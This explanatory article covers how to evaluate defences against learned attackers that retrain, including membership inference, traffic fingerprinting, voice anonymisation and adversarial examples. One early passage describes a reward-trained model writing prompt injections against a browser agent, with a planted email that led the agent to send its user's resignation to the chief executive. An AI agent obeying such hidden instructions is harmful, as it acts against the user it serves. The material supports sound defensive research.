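# Defences against learned attackers, and whether they hold when the attacker retrains

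## What is a learned attacker, and what does retraining change?

A learned attacker is one whose method is a machine-learning model, fitted to data or trained by trial and error. For example, a data broker can fit a model that guesses strangers' politics from the pages they have liked, and a security team can train a language model to write emails that divert an automated assistant from its work. Learned attackers belong to adversarial machine learning, the branch of computer security that studies attacks on machine-learning models and attacks made with them. The field's best-known results are about attacks on models, such as altering a few pixels of a photograph so that an image classifier gives it the wrong label. A learned attacker's owner can also retrain it, which means training the model again on data or feedback from a defended system.

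A tester can evaluate a defence using a learned attacker trained before the defence existed (an oblivious attacker), or can retrain the attacker with the defence in place. The two tests often disagree, and sometimes the defence that does better in one is useless in the other.

### Three kinds of learned attacker

The most common kind of learned attacker is a classifier that infers private facts. *Defending against Machine Learning based Inference Attacks via Adversarial Examples* (Jia and Gong, 2019) describes one on a social network. The attacker collects the profiles of users who disclose both their page likes and, say, their political views, trains a classifier to predict the views from the likes, and then runs it on people who disclose only their likes. Cambridge Analytica did this to many Facebook users, in the scandal that broke in 2018. Attackers use the same method to identify the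 author of an anonymous text from its style, or to recover a cryptographic key from a machine's power consumption.

Sometimes attackers can generate their own training data. In website fingerprinting, an eavesdropper guesses which page someone is visiting from the sizes and timing of encrypted packets. The eavesdropper in *Lightening the Load* (2025) collects training data by visiting the pages of interest and recording the traffic. Such attacks exceed 90% accuracy in controlled experiments, but Deng, Chen and colleagues found in *Beyond a Single Perspective* (2025) that many of them degrade badly under realistic conditions, such as several open tabs.

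Another kind of attacker is a model trained on data collected from the people the defence is meant to protect. For example, a company might copy portraits from public web pages and train a face recogniser on them. This kind overlaps with inference classifiers, which also learn from data that somebody gathered, but here the defender alters the training data rather than the input to a finished classifier. Jia and Gong suggest, for instance, that a social network could plant fake users with misleading likes and attributes, so that anyone who trains on its profiles gets a bad classifier. They add that an attacker could try to detect the fakes and remove them before training.

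The remaining kind learns from reward. The model tries things without being given correct answers, and training strengthens whatever succeeded. OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) describes a language model trained this way to attack the company's own browser agent. It uses prompt injection, which means hiding instructions in material that a language model reads to divert it from its user's task. The attacking model drafts an injection, a simulator predicts how the agent would respond, and the attacking model revises its draft using the agent's full reasoning and actions. In one attack it found, an email sat in a user's inbox until the user asked for an out-of-office reply. The agent read the email and sent the user's resignation to the chief executive instead.

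Game-playing programs can also be learned attackers. An adversarial policy is an agent trained to make one particular opponent fail, and it need not play well in general. Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, trained such agents against a frozen copy of KataGo, the strongest open-source Go program.

### Training, fine-tuning and adversarial examples

A model of any of these kinds contains a large set of adjustable numbers, its weights. Training changes the weights step by step so that the model makes fewer errors on its examples or earns more reward. Retraining from scratch discards the old weights, while fine-tuning continues training from them. Fine-tuning usually takes much less computation because most of what the model learned is still useful. Tseng and colleagues report an example in which KataGo's developer had hardened the program against a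 known adversarial policy until that policy never won. Fine-tuning the policy against the hardened program brought its win rate back to 92%, using 8% of the computation that the defence had used.

An adversarial example is an input changed slightly so that a model gets it wrong. Both attackers and defenders can make them. A defender might add a few ratings or likes to a user's profile, chosen so that an inference classifier reports the wrong city. The defender does not have the attacker's classifier, so it trains a substitute, finds changes that fool it, and relies on the same changes fooling other classifiers. This often works, because models trained on similar data tend to share mistakes. But those models had never seen such changes, and a model trained on altered profiles may not make the same mistakes.

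### Oblivious success, retrained success and the gap

U(a,d) is the success of attacker a against defence d. It can be any measure where higher is better for the attacker, such as the share of correct guesses, win rate or attack success rate. The attacker trained with no defence present is a0.

An oblivious test measures U(a0,d). A retrained test aims at the maximum of U(a,d) over a, where a ranges over all the attackers that training could produce within the threat model, that is, within the stated assumptions about what the attacker knows, can do and can spend. The attacker that reaches this maximum is the best response to d. The retraining gap is the difference:

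gap(d) = max over a of U(a,d) − U(a0,d)

The gap measures how much an oblivious test overstates the strength of a defence. It is never negative, because a0 is itself one of the attackers in the range. It does not measure how good the defence is, since a defence that does nothing has a gap of zero when a0 was already the best attacker against it.

In a small example, a private bit is 0 or 1 with equal chance, and the attacker sees a signal that matches the bit 90% of the time. With no defence, an attacker who trains on labelled examples soon learns to repeat the signal, so the attacker's accuracy without a defence, a0, is 90%.

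Now the defender flips the signal with probability q before the attacker sees it. The released signal matches the bit in two cases: the original matched and nobody flipped it, or the original was wrong and the flip corrected it. The attacker who repeats the signal is therefore right with probability

0.9(1 − q) + 0.1q = 0.9 − 0.8q.

A retrained attacker can repeat the signal, reverse it, or ignore it and always guess the same value. Repeating is right with probability 0.9 − 0.8q. Reversing is right whenever repeating is wrong, which has probability 0.1 + 0.8q. The better of these two rules is therefore right at least half the time, and a constant guess is right exactly half the time, so ignoring the signal never helps. Choosing among the rules at random doesn't help either, because it only averages their success rates. The retrained attacker's success rate is the larger of 0.9 − 0.8q and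 0.1 + 0.8q.

| Flip probability q | Oblivious attacker | Retrained attacker | Retraining gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90% | 90% | 0 |
| 0.25 | 70% | 70% | 0 |
| 0.5 | 50% | 50% | 0 |
| 0.75 | 30% | 70% | 40 points |
| 1 | 10% | 90% | 80 points |

A defender who trusts the oblivious test will choose q = 1, where the attacker is right only 10% of the time. But flipping every signal removes no information, so an attacker who learns to reverse the flip is right 90% of the time, as if there were no defence. Setting q = 0.5 looks weaker on the oblivious test, where the attacker is right 50% of the time, but no attacker can do better by retraining because the released signal no longer depends on the bit. This also makes the signal useless to everyone else. The success rate of the best possible classifier is one minus the Bayes error, which is the error rate that no amount of training can beat.

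Retraining also needs the fewest labelled examples where the oblivious test is most misleading. At q = 1, an attacker who sees three labelled examples of the defended signal and goes with the majority will pick the right rule about 97% of the time. At q = 0.55, where reversing the signal gives the right answer only 54% of the time, the attacker needs more than five hundred examples to pick the right rule as reliably.

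### The gap in measured defences

Real defences seldom flip everything, but measurements show the same pattern. *Adaptive Traffic Camouflage* (Worae, Mastorakis and colleagues, 2026) tested a defence for internet-connected household devices, whose encrypted traffic reveals what they are. A controller pads, splits or delays packets, choosing a treatment for each ten-second window. The attackers were five classifiers that identify the device from the shape of its traffic. The researchers trained them first on clean traffic alone and then, from scratch, on clean traffic plus traffic that the defence had altered. The scores below are averages over the five classifiers, on a scale from 0 to 1 that gives each type of device equal weight.

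| Dataset | No defence | Oblivious attacker | Retrained attacker | Retraining gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIC-IoT-2022 | 0.917 | 0.796 | 0.925 | 0.129 |
| IoT Sentinel | 0.895 | 0.687 | 0.791 | 0.104 |
| UNSW | 0.854 | 0.732 | 0.832 | 0.100 |

The gaps are similar across the datasets, but the amount of protection left after retraining differs. On IoT Sentinel, half of the drop in the attacker's score remains, compared with less than a fifth on UNSW and none on CIC-IoT-2022. The retrained attackers also had more traffic to learn from, which may be why they slightly beat the undefended score on CIC-IoT-2022. They did as well as before when the controller produced a new random version of the defended traffic.

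Retraining also changed the order of the defences. On UNSW, picking a treatment at random was the worst of the four defences against the oblivious attacker, at 0.781. After the attacker retrained, it was at 0.796, within 0.004 of the best, and the controller was last. The UNSW test traffic covers only four days, so small differences deserve little weight, but the ranking against the oblivious attacker was clearly a poor guide to the ranking after retraining.

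Nobody can try every attacker, so even when a test retrains the attacker, the measured score is only a lower bound on the maximum attacker success. Voice anonymisation, which makes a recording sound like a different speaker, shows how loose this bound can be. Its usual measure is the equal error rate, which is the error rate of a speaker-recognition system set so that false matches and missed matches are equally common. A rate of 50% means that the attacker is guessing. *The First VoicePrivacy Attacker Challenge* (Tomashenko, Miao and colleagues, 2025) defines a system's privacy as the lowest equal error rate among all attackers, which corresponds to the maximum attacker success.

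The baseline attacker in *The Third VoicePrivacy Challenge* (Tomashenko, Miao and colleagues, 2026) had already been retrained on anonymised speech. Competing teams still built attackers with error rates 25 to 44% lower across seven anonymisation systems. For six of the seven, the best attack came from a team that fine-tuned an existing speaker-recognition model on the anonymised recordings. The stronger attacks also changed the ranking of the systems. The paper concludes that a high error rate can come from an attacker that generalises poorly rather than from strong anonymisation.

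### Three things called adaptation

Researchers use the word "adaptive" for several activities, and only one of them is retraining.

An attacker can search for a new input by running the same method again on the defended system until something gets through. Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), in *The Attacker Moves Second*, did this to defences of language models using several tools, including a genetic algorithm that keeps the most successful prompts and varies them. *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models* (2026) distinguishes between the damage from the single attack that does best on average and the average damage when the attacker picks the best attack for each input. Over the same set of attacks, the second is at least as large as the first. In the notation above, a search procedure counts as one attacker a, however many inputs it tries.

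An attacker can also change strategy by hand. Nasr and colleagues held a competition in which more than 500 people tried to get past defences this way. The change can be small. *Tokenizer Tokens Tell Training Tales* (2026) covers membership inference, which means guessing whether given data went into a training set. Against one defence, a naive attacker scored 0.548 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. After switching to a different statistic, the attacker scored 0.694.

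*The VoicePrivacy 2020 Challenge* (2021) describes a case similar to the flipped bit. An anonymisation system called K2 pushed the error rate above 50% for an attacker who compared disguised recordings with undisguised reference recordings. When the attacker put the reference recordings through K2 as well, the error rate fell to 3.75%, compared with 3.29% for unprotected speech. K2 had made voices sound very different from the originals but left them easy to tell apart. The attacker used the same speaker-recognition model in both tests, without retraining it.

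Retraining changes the weights of the attacker's model. In one of the attacks by Nasr and colleagues, a language model proposes prompts, and a training algorithm updates its weights according to how well they worked. In speech, Pierre Champion's thesis *Anonymizing Speech* (2023) distinguishes an "ignorant" attacker, who does not know that the voice has been disguised, from a "lazy-informed" one, who disguises the reference recordings too, and a "semi-informed" one, who also retrains the recognition model on disguised speech. Champion regards the semi-informed attacker as the most realistic. When the organisers of the 2020 challenge retrained their recognition model in this way for six anonymisation systems, its error rate fell below the lazy-informed attacker's for all six. So a defence that has withstood an "adaptive" attack may have faced only a new search or procedure that still used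 the old model.

A defender who publishes U(a0,d) as the protection that d provides is claiming that no attacker within the threat model does better than a0. In the bit example, this is true for any q up to 0.5, whether or not the attacker retrains. Above 0.5, it is true only if the attacker never learns to reverse the signal, perhaps because it lacks three labelled examples. A defender who reports U(a0,d) in that case needs grounds for assuming that the attacker won't learn to do so.

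## Why do security evaluations let the attacker move last?

Security researchers usually assume that an attacker may change its methods after seeing a defence. This reasoning comes from cryptography and is older than computers.

### Kerckhoffs's principle

In 1883 the Dutch cryptographer Auguste Kerckhoffs published six design rules for military ciphers. Under the second rule, a cipher must not require secrecy and should cause no trouble if it falls into enemy hands. Cryptographers now call this Kerckhoffs's principle, which requires that a system stay secure even if the enemy knows everything about it except the key. The reason is largely practical. Many people hold copies of a cipher machine or a program, so the design will probably leak, and replacing it everywhere is slow. A key is short, and its users can change it whenever they like.

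*On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) applies the principle to defences of machine-learning models. It allows a defender to keep a small amount of information secret if the defender can easily replace it after a leak and an attacker cannot work it out by querying the system. Random numbers drawn afresh for each input qualify, as long as the attacker is allowed to know their distribution. If the defender instead adds the same random vector to every output, an attacker can recover it by subtracting the expected output from the observed one, so that vector does not qualify.

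The flipped-bit defence from the previous section can fall on either side of this line, depending on how often the defender tosses the coin. At q = 0.5 the design can be public, because the key is a separate coin toss for each signal. Suppose the defender instead tosses one coin at the start and then flips either every signal or none. An attacker without labelled examples is still right only half the time. After three labelled examples, the attacker picks the right rule 97% of the time and so reads new signals correctly about 88% of the time. Whenever the defended data reveal a fixed secret, an attacker can recover it by retraining, even if nobody leaks the design.

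### What the attacker knows

Barreno, Nelson and colleagues (2010), in *The security of machine learning*, study defensive classifiers, such as spam filters and intrusion detectors. They assume that the attacker knows the training algorithm and, in many cases, some or all of the training data, preferring to err by overestimating the attacker. They note that a defender can seldom keep training data completely secret, because the data must resemble what the system meets in the real world.

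Many learning methods assume that training data and later data come from the same distribution, which Barreno and colleagues call the stationarity assumption. An attacker breaks this assumption by changing what it sends to the classifier. When the attacker is the one using a classifier, the defence breaks the assumption instead, by changing the data. The attacker's existing classifier then fails partly because it learned from a different distribution, and retraining on defended data removes that mismatch.

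In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, Carlini and Wagner (2017) tested ten methods for detecting adversarial examples before they reach an image classifier. They used three levels of attacker knowledge taken from earlier work.

| Level | What the attacker knows | How the tester builds the attack |
|---|---|---|
| Zero knowledge | The classifier, but not that a detector exists | Attack the undefended classifier |
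| Limited knowledge | The kind of detector and how the defender trained it | Train a substitute on separate data, attack that, and try the results on the real system |
| Perfect knowledge | The detector and all its parameters | Attack the classifier and detector together |

Two of the detectors were neural networks trained to recognise adversarial images. On handwritten digits, they caught 98% and 98.5% of the zero-knowledge attacks. The perfect-knowledge attacks succeeded every time and needed changes only about 10% larger than those that fooled the undefended classifier. Of the ten methods, five added no robustness, three added a little, and two helped only on simple datasets.

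The zero-knowledge attacker is the oblivious attacker a0. A learned attacker that retrains doesn't fit neatly into the table, because it may know nothing about the design but still have plenty of data from the defended system. In the bit example with q = 1, knowing the design or having that data is enough to reverse the flip.

Carlini and colleagues see no reason to study a zero-knowledge attacker as a threat model. Carlini and Wagner had included one only to show that some detectors failed even against it. By 2019 they regretted not saying so explicitly, and they asked other researchers to stop citing their paper to justify such tests.

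### Adaptive attacks and the defences they broke

In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) define an adaptive attack as one the attacker builds after the defence is completely specified, using knowledge of the defence and limited only by the threat model. Retraining is one way to build such an attack. If the defender changes anything after the test, the attacker can start again. Athalye and colleagues compare a final adaptive attack to the held-out data researchers use to test a finished model.

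Athalye and colleagues applied this standard to nine image-classifier defences from ICLR 2018, a leading machine learning conference. All nine were claimed to be robust against an attacker who can see the model's weights. Such an attacker normally follows the gradient, which shows how to change each pixel to increase the classifier's error fastest. Seven of the defences made the gradient missing, wrong or random, so the usual attacks stalled even though adversarial examples still existed. Athalye and colleagues replaced the steps that disrupted the gradient with smooth approximations, or averaged over the randomness, and broke six of the seven completely and the other partly.

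One of the six defences resized and padded each image at random. Its designers had considered an attack over many random choices computationally impossible, and their own strongest attack left the classifier with 32.8% accuracy. An attack that averaged over the random choices reduced accuracy to zero. The two defences that kept their claimed robustness both used adversarial training, which trains the classifier on adversarial examples. The better of them still had 47% accuracy under attack.

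Researchers then began to run adaptive tests themselves. Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) report in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* that the share of new defences with such a test rose from close to zero in 2017 to a third in 2018 and nearly all by 2020. They examined thirteen defences from leading conferences and got past all of them using only well-known techniques. Many of the original tests had reused an attack designed for an earlier defence.

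Tramèr and colleagues say that an attack that ignores the defence is useful only as a sanity check, and recommend putting its results in an appendix. A defence that fails this check needs no further testing, but passing is little evidence that the defence works. They add an informal rule that for any given attack, someone can build a weak defence that stops it. The rule also covers adaptive attacks designed for earlier defences, so no fixed set of attacks can show that a new defence is robust.

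These results are old and mostly concern image classifiers. Tramèr and colleagues chose their thirteen defences to illustrate different strategies, so the fact that they broke all thirteen is not an estimate of how often defences fail. The practice of letting the attacker move last has outlasted those defences, and Nasr and colleagues used it in 2025 to test defences of language models.

### Leader-follower games

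In a leader-follower game, also called a Stackelberg game, one player commits to a choice and the other sees it before responding. The defender is usually the leader, because nobody can attack a product or dataset until the defender releases it. In the basic game that Barreno and colleagues describe, the defender chooses a learning procedure, then the attacker chooses a procedure for producing inputs, and the errors are counted after both choices.

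A leader who expects the best response should choose the defence d that gives

min over d of max over a of U(a,d).

In an invented example of website fingerprinting, an eavesdropper guesses which site a user is visiting from either the sizes of packets or their timing. The defender can pad packets to disguise their sizes or delay them to disguise their timing, but cannot do both in the same session. The table shows the percentage of the eavesdropper's guesses that are correct.

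| Defence | Attacker uses sizes | Attacker uses timing | Best response |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90 | 70 | 90 |
| Pad packets | 20 | 70 | 70 |
| Delay packets | 90 | 20 | 90 |

An attacker trained on undefended traffic uses sizes, so in an oblivious test, where it isn't retrained on padded traffic, it is right only 20% of the time. This test lets the defender move last, because the attacker can't adapt to the padding. If the attacker moves last, it retrains, switches to timing and is right 70% of the time. Padding is still the best defence in the table, but it lowers the attacker's success rate from 90% by 20 points instead of 70.

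The defender can do better by choosing between the defences at random. If it pads each session with probability 7/12 and delays it otherwise, an attacker who uses sizes is right with probability 7/12 × 20% + 5/12 × 90%, which is about 49%. An attacker who uses timing is right with probability 7/12 × 70% + 5/12 × 20%, also about 49%. The defender can publish these odds, but the choice made for each session must stay secret, like a cryptographic key. This is hard because packets padded to a single length are easy to recognise, so an attacker can use timing on the padded sessions and sizes on the rest. That attacker is right about 78% of the time, so the defender would have done better to pad every session.

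More generally, let d0 be the defence that looks best in the oblivious test. Then

U(a0,d0) ≤ min over d of max over a of U(a,d) ≤ max over a of U(a,d0).

With hidden draws, the defender in the example reports 20% but gets 70%, while the best available defence would have given 49%. A real defender would also account for the overhead of padding and delay, which can change the choice of defence but not the order of moves.

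This way of thinking entered machine learning through spam filtering. In 2004, Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues observed in *Adversarial Classification* that a classifier can degrade rapidly after deployment as its adversary learns to defeat it. Developers usually rebuilt the filter by hand each time. Dalvi and colleagues instead treated filtering as a game and built a classifier that is optimal given the spammer's optimal strategy. In their experiments, it greatly outperformed a classifier trained in the standard way. In *Adversarial Learning*, Lowd and Meek called it unrealistic to assume that the attacker knows the classifier perfectly, and studied how an attacker could reverse-engineer it. Researchers still disagree about which attackers are realistic.

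*Stackelberg Games for Adversarial Prediction Problems* (Brückner and Scheffer, 2011) models spam filtering as a game in which the filter is chosen first and the sender responds to it. Solving the game requires solving one optimisation problem inside another, because the sender's best response is different for each candidate filter. The model also assumes that the sender knows everything about the filter, which is usually pessimistic because email providers do not publish their filters in detail.

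Strategic classification applies the same order of moves to people who aren't necessarily attackers. For example, a bank might publish a rule for granting loans, knowing that applicants will then change whatever most easily improves their scores. The bank should choose the rule that works best after the applicants have responded.

Exact solutions to these games can be hard to compute. Li, Vorobeychik and Chen (2016), in *A General Retraining Framework for Scalable Adversarial Classification*, mention an earlier method that could handle only 10 to 30 features. Their alternative trains a classifier, simulates how an attacker would alter each malicious example to evade it, adds the altered examples to the training data, and retrains. This repeats until the simulated attacker produces nothing new, which took 5 to 20 rounds in their experiments. The final training loss is then an upper bound on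 the classifier's loss against the simulated attacker, at least on the training examples. Li and colleagues acknowledge that the bound no longer applies if real attackers find better alterations than the simulated one does.

### When both sides keep adapting

Some defences also change while an attack is under way. *The Adaptive Arms Race* (Tsingenopoulos, Rimmer and colleagues, 2023) studies attackers who see only an image classifier's final label and improve an adversarial image one query at a time. Successive queries tend to resemble one another, so a defence called Blacklight rejects any that look too similar to earlier ones. A later attack, OARS, got past Blacklight by adjusting its queries based on which ones were rejected.

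Tsingenopoulos and colleagues call an attack "adapted" if a person has configured it for a particular defence, and "self-adaptive" if it adjusts itself during the interaction. Their self-adaptive attacker uses reinforcement learning (training by reward) to tune two sets of controls together. One set determines how the attacker searches for an adversarial image, including the size of its steps. The other disguises the queries, for example by rotating the image slightly, which makes the queries look less alike without changing the classifier's answer.

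They propose that defences should learn in the same way, so that attack and defence form a zero-sum game in which one side's gain is the other's loss. Tsingenopoulos, Rimmer and colleagues explain why in a shorter paper, *On Adaptive Decision-Based Attacks and Defenses*. If a defence never changes, an attacker can treat it as a fixed part of the environment and train a best response to it. In their experiments on image classification, the self-adaptive attacks outperformed OARS, and their new defence fully withstood it. They still conclude that self-adaptive attackers inevitably get past defences that only reject or mislead queries by a fixed policy.

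The attacker still moves last even when the defence learns. The defence follows some rule for updating itself, and under Kerckhoffs's principle the attacker may know that rule. In this case, d stands for the whole updating rule, and a tester still has to look for the attacker that does best against it.

### Signs of a weak adaptive test

Moving last helps an attacker only if it retrains effectively. The retraining gap is never negative in principle, so if the retrained attacker scores lower than the oblivious one in an experiment, either the training went wrong or the test was too small to compare them. The tester should find out which, and keep the old attacker as a candidate.

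A very small gain from adapting the attack can also be suspicious. One of the thirteen defences that Tramèr and colleagues examined blends each image with several others before classifying it. Its designers reported 63.4% accuracy under an oblivious attack and roughly 57% under an adaptive one, compared with 42.5% for the same model without the defence. Tramèr and colleagues saw the closeness of the first two figures as a warning sign. The adaptive attack had averaged the results of several failed attacks. When they averaged the gradient at every step instead, accuracy fell to 43.9%, which removed almost all of the apparent protection. A small gap is a reason to check the attacker, but it doesn't prove that the test is weak, since the gap in the bit example is exactly zero for every q up to 0.5.

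Athalye and colleagues list other symptoms. Random guessing may find adversarial examples that an optimising attack misses, or an attacker who can see inside the model may do worse than one who sees only its outputs. An attack's success rate may also fail to rise to 100% as larger changes to the input are allowed. Tramèr and colleagues used this last symptom to spot a faulty test of a speech-recognition defence, in which an attack with no limit on distortion still sometimes failed. Their own attack always succeeded, and needed only slightly more distortion than an attack on the undefended system.

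Similar checks work for learned attackers. More training data should not make the attacker worse, and an attacker trained by the same procedure should match a0 when the defence is switched off. Carlini and colleagues also recommend trying a new attack on defences that are already known to be broken. The bit defence with q = 1 would be suitable. If a training procedure cannot raise the attacker's success against it from 10% to nearly 90%, the procedure is too weak to be much use for evaluating any other defence.

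Even when an evaluation has no obvious mistakes, its result can depend heavily on the attack's settings. Tramèr and colleagues took a defence that combines several models and reran its designers' own attack, which left 48% accuracy. Tripling the step size reduced this to 26%, and running 250 steps reduced it to 10%. Repeating the attack three times on each image left 7%, and adding a different kind of attack eventually brought accuracy to zero. The defence was the same throughout, so anyone who had stopped earlier would have overestimated the protection it gave.

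As with voice anonymisation, the measured score is only a lower bound on the attacker's possible success. Establishing an upper bound requires a proof, however many attacks have failed.

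## Can a defence work by fooling the attacker's classifier?

Several defences use adversarial examples to fool the attacker's classifier. This should damage the data less than random noise does, because the defender changes only what affects the classifier's output. But a change that misleads one classifier may leave the private fact in the data, where another classifier could still detect it.

### How AttriGuard chooses its noise

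Jia and Gong (2018), in *AttriGuard*, built such a defence for people whose public app ratings reveal where they live. The defender is a program on the user's own device, such as a browser extension, that alters the ratings before anyone else sees them. It has access to neither the attacker's classifier nor the user's true city. Jia and Gong withheld the city because a defender that held everyone's private attributes would expose them all if someone broke into it.

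The defender first trains its own classifier, C, on people who disclose both their ratings and their city. A list x holds one user's ratings, with a zero for every app the user has not rated. For each possible city i, the defender looks for the change rᵢ that alters the fewest ratings and makes C answer i:

minimise nᵢ subject to C(x + rᵢ) = i,

where nᵢ is the number of ratings that rᵢ alters. The search is greedy. At each step the program finds the single rating that would do most to push C towards city i, changes it, and stops as soon as C answers i. In the experiments, each change either gave an app five stars or deleted a rating. For the city that C already predicts, the smallest change is no change at all.

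The defender then picks a city at random and applies the change for that city. It starts from a target distribution p, such as an equal chance for every city, or each city's share among the users who disclose it. Following p exactly might alter too many ratings, so the defender looks for the distribution M that is closest to p while keeping the average number of altered ratings within a budget β:

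minimise Σ pᵢ log(pᵢ / Mᵢ) subject to Σ Mᵢnᵢ ≤ β, Σ Mᵢ = 1 and every Mᵢ > 0.

The sum on the left is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one distribution is from another. The problem is convex, which means that any local minimum is the best solution overall. When the budget is tight, the solution is

Mᵢ = pᵢ / (μnᵢ + λ), with μ = (1 − λ)/β.

That leaves one unknown, λ, which the program finds numerically by requiring the average number of changes to equal β.

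Suppose there are three cities with equal targets. C already predicts the first, and the other two need 4 and 10 changes. With a budget of two changes on average, λ is 1/2 and μ is 1/4, so the defender picks the cities with probabilities 2/3, 2/9 and 1/9. The average number of changes is then 4 × 2/9 + 10 × 1/9 = 2. Without the budget, each city would have probability 1/3 and the average would be 4.7. A tight budget therefore makes the defender leave the profile unchanged more often.

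This procedure does not use the attacker's classifier, so the defence depends on that classifier making the same mistakes as C, which is called transfer.

### How well AttriGuard worked

Jia and Gong tested AttriGuard on 16,238 Google Play users in 25 cities, who had rated an average of 23 apps each out of 10,000. Without a defence, most of the attackers' classifiers predicted the right city for 38 to 44% of the test users, compared with 10% for always guessing the most common city. When AttriGuard changed at most four ratings per user on average, the accuracy of several attacks fell by 75%, to about that 10% baseline. Even when the attacker and defender trained their classifiers on separate sets of users, the attacker's accuracy stayed below 15%.

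Some of these attackers had adapted to the defence, and one had retrained. It ran AttriGuard on the profiles in its own training data and trained a neural network on the results. This network did almost no better than the one trained on clean profiles, so the measured retraining gap was close to zero. Jia and Gong explain that training on adversarial examples gives little protection against noise built up over many steps. But AttriGuard computes its noise from C, which stays the same when the attacker retrains, so the attacker had trained on exactly this kind of noise. The explanation would make sense if the defender crafted fresh noise against the retrained network. The attacker may instead have had too little data, with about 14,600 training users spread over 25 cities and 10,000 apps.

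Another attacker tried to remove the noise before classifying. It approximated the table of ratings with 500 patterns, which should smooth out ratings that don't fit a user's tastes. Its accuracy was the lowest of the trained attacks on undefended data, at 27%, but it fell the slowest. Once the budget exceeded three changes, this attack beat every other except a random forest (a classifier that combines many decision trees). Its accuracy still fell towards the 10% baseline as the budget grew. AttriGuard therefore passed a test against retrained attackers, though the test used one network design and one dataset. Jia and Gong acknowledge that an attacker might find a better way to detect the noise.

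### Hiding who was in the training data

*MemGuard* (Jia, Salem and colleagues, 2019) applied the same two-step plan to membership inference, in which an attacker tries to tell whether a particular example was used to train a model, such as a patient's record in a medical model. A classifier usually returns a confidence score for each possible label, and it tends to be more confident about examples it was trained on. To exploit this, the attacker trains imitation models, called shadow models, on its own data. Since it knows which examples went into them, it can use their scores to train a second classifier that tells members of the training set from non-members.

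MemGuard's defender trains a membership classifier too. For each query, it looks for the smallest change to the scores that makes its classifier say there is a 50% chance that the example is a member. The change must leave the model's top label as it was. The defender then adds the change with probability

p = min(ε/d, 1),

where d is the size of the change and ε is the average distortion allowed. If the change would not bring the membership classifier closer to 50%, p is zero.

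Jia and colleagues considered making the membership classifier wrong every time, but an attacker who knew this could reverse its answers, as in the flipped-bit example. They also saw that repeated queries could undo the randomness, because an attacker who received both the true and the altered scores for one input could use their frequencies to work out which were real. MemGuard therefore makes its random choice once for each input and always returns the same scores for it.

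With enough noise, every attack that Jia and colleagues tried on a dataset of location check-ins did no better than random guessing, which is right 50% of the time. In *Systematic Evaluation of Privacy Risks of Machine Learning Models*, Song and Mittal (2020) repeated the test on this dataset and on Texas hospital records. The table shows the accuracy of the best attack in each case.

| Dataset | No defence | MemGuard, original test | MemGuard, re-test |
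|---|---|---|---|
| Location check-ins | 81.1% | 50.1% | 69.1% |
| Hospital records | 79.4% | 50.3% | 74.2% |

Song and Mittal argue that the attacker should defend its shadow models in the same way as the target, and then learn from those. Their own attacks use shadow models only to set a confidence threshold for each label, and do not need a better neural network. If the target's confidence in an example's correct label is above the threshold, the attacker guesses that the example is a member. This attack was right 69.1% of the time on the location data.

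The attack that reached 74.2% was even simpler, guessing "member" whenever the model's top label was correct. The hospital model correctly labelled 99.95% of its training records and 51.8% of other records, so this rule works about 74% of the time. MemGuard never changes the top label, so the attack does exactly as well with or without it. If a model overfits this much, an attacker can get at least that accuracy against any defence that leaves the top label unchanged.

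Retraining therefore explains only part of the difference between the two tests. An attacker who had never heard of MemGuard could have used the top-label rule. The original test had mostly tried neural networks that read the confidence scores, which MemGuard had altered.

The two papers describe the original adaptive test differently. Jia and colleagues write that their attacker trained on noise generated by MemGuard's own first step. Song and Mittal write that the attacker knew there would be noise but not the exact algorithm, and trained with a general method for making classifiers robust. Either way, a simple threshold succeeded where a retrained neural network had failed. MemGuard did help somewhat, lowering the best attack's accuracy by 12 points on the location data and 5 points on the hospital records.

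Song and Mittal found a similar problem with adversarial regularisation, which trains the protected model to mislead a membership classifier that is learning alongside it. In the original tests, the attacker's accuracy was 51.6% on shopping records and 51.0% on hospital records. In the re-test, it was 59.5% and 58.6%. Stopping ordinary training early, at a similar model accuracy, gave almost the same protection without an opposing classifier.

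Other tests of membership privacy have also been too lenient. Aerni, Zhang and Tramèr (2024), in *Evaluations of Machine Learning Privacy Defenses are Misleading*, re-examined five defences without proofs and found that earlier tests had underestimated the leakage by an order of magnitude. They adapted the attack to each defence, but they also measured leakage for the most vulnerable examples instead of averaging over the dataset, so adaptation accounts for only some of the increase. To show the problem with averages, they describe a "defence" that reveals whether one particular person was in the training data and nothing about anyone else. It looks almost perfectly private on average, and even more so as the dataset grows.

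None of the five defences did as well as training with a little of the random noise used in differential privacy, at similar model accuracy. There was too little noise to give a meaningful privacy guarantee, so this method was also an empirical defence.

### Noise in processor activity and web traffic

Programs that share a processor leave traces in its performance counters, which count events such as cache misses. In *DeepCloak*, İnci, Eisenbarth and Sunar (2018) trained a neural network to identify which of 20 encryption routines was running from 10 milliseconds of counter readings. It was right more than 99% of the time. They then tried ten ways of adding noise to the readings, and all ten fooled the network. In practice, a companion program could produce some of this noise by performing extra operations.

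İnci and colleagues next retrained the network on altered readings and tested it on 100,000 of the old adversarial examples from each method. Depending on the method, between 4% and 99% of the examples no longer fooled it. The share was above 80% for half of the methods.

They still consider the defence a success, because the defender can craft new noise against the retrained network. The new noise fooled that network, and for most methods the changes were about as large as before. But in this test the defender moves last and has access to the retrained network, which an eavesdropper would have no reason to share. If the attacker retrains in private, the relevant result is how well the old noise worked against the retrained network, which varied enormously.

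Website fingerprinting gives a clearer comparison. In *Mockingbird*, Rahman, Imani and colleagues (2019) studied users of Tor, a network that hides who is communicating with whom by relaying encrypted traffic through several computers. They adapted a standard method for making adversarial images so that it added dummy packets to web traffic. This reduced the accuracy of a leading attack, Deep Fingerprinting, from 98% to 3% when the attacker had not trained on defended traffic. After the attacker retrained on defended traffic, its accuracy was 97%.

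Rahman and colleagues concluded that the noise was too predictable, because it followed the gradient of one classifier. Their alternative, Mockingbird, imitates other websites:

1. It draws a random set of recorded visits to other sites and picks the one most similar to the real visit.
2. It adds packets to make the real visit look more like the chosen one. It cannot remove packets without losing data.
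3. It stops when its own classifier has less than 1% confidence in the true site.
4. If progress stalls before then, it draws a new set and continues towards a new target.

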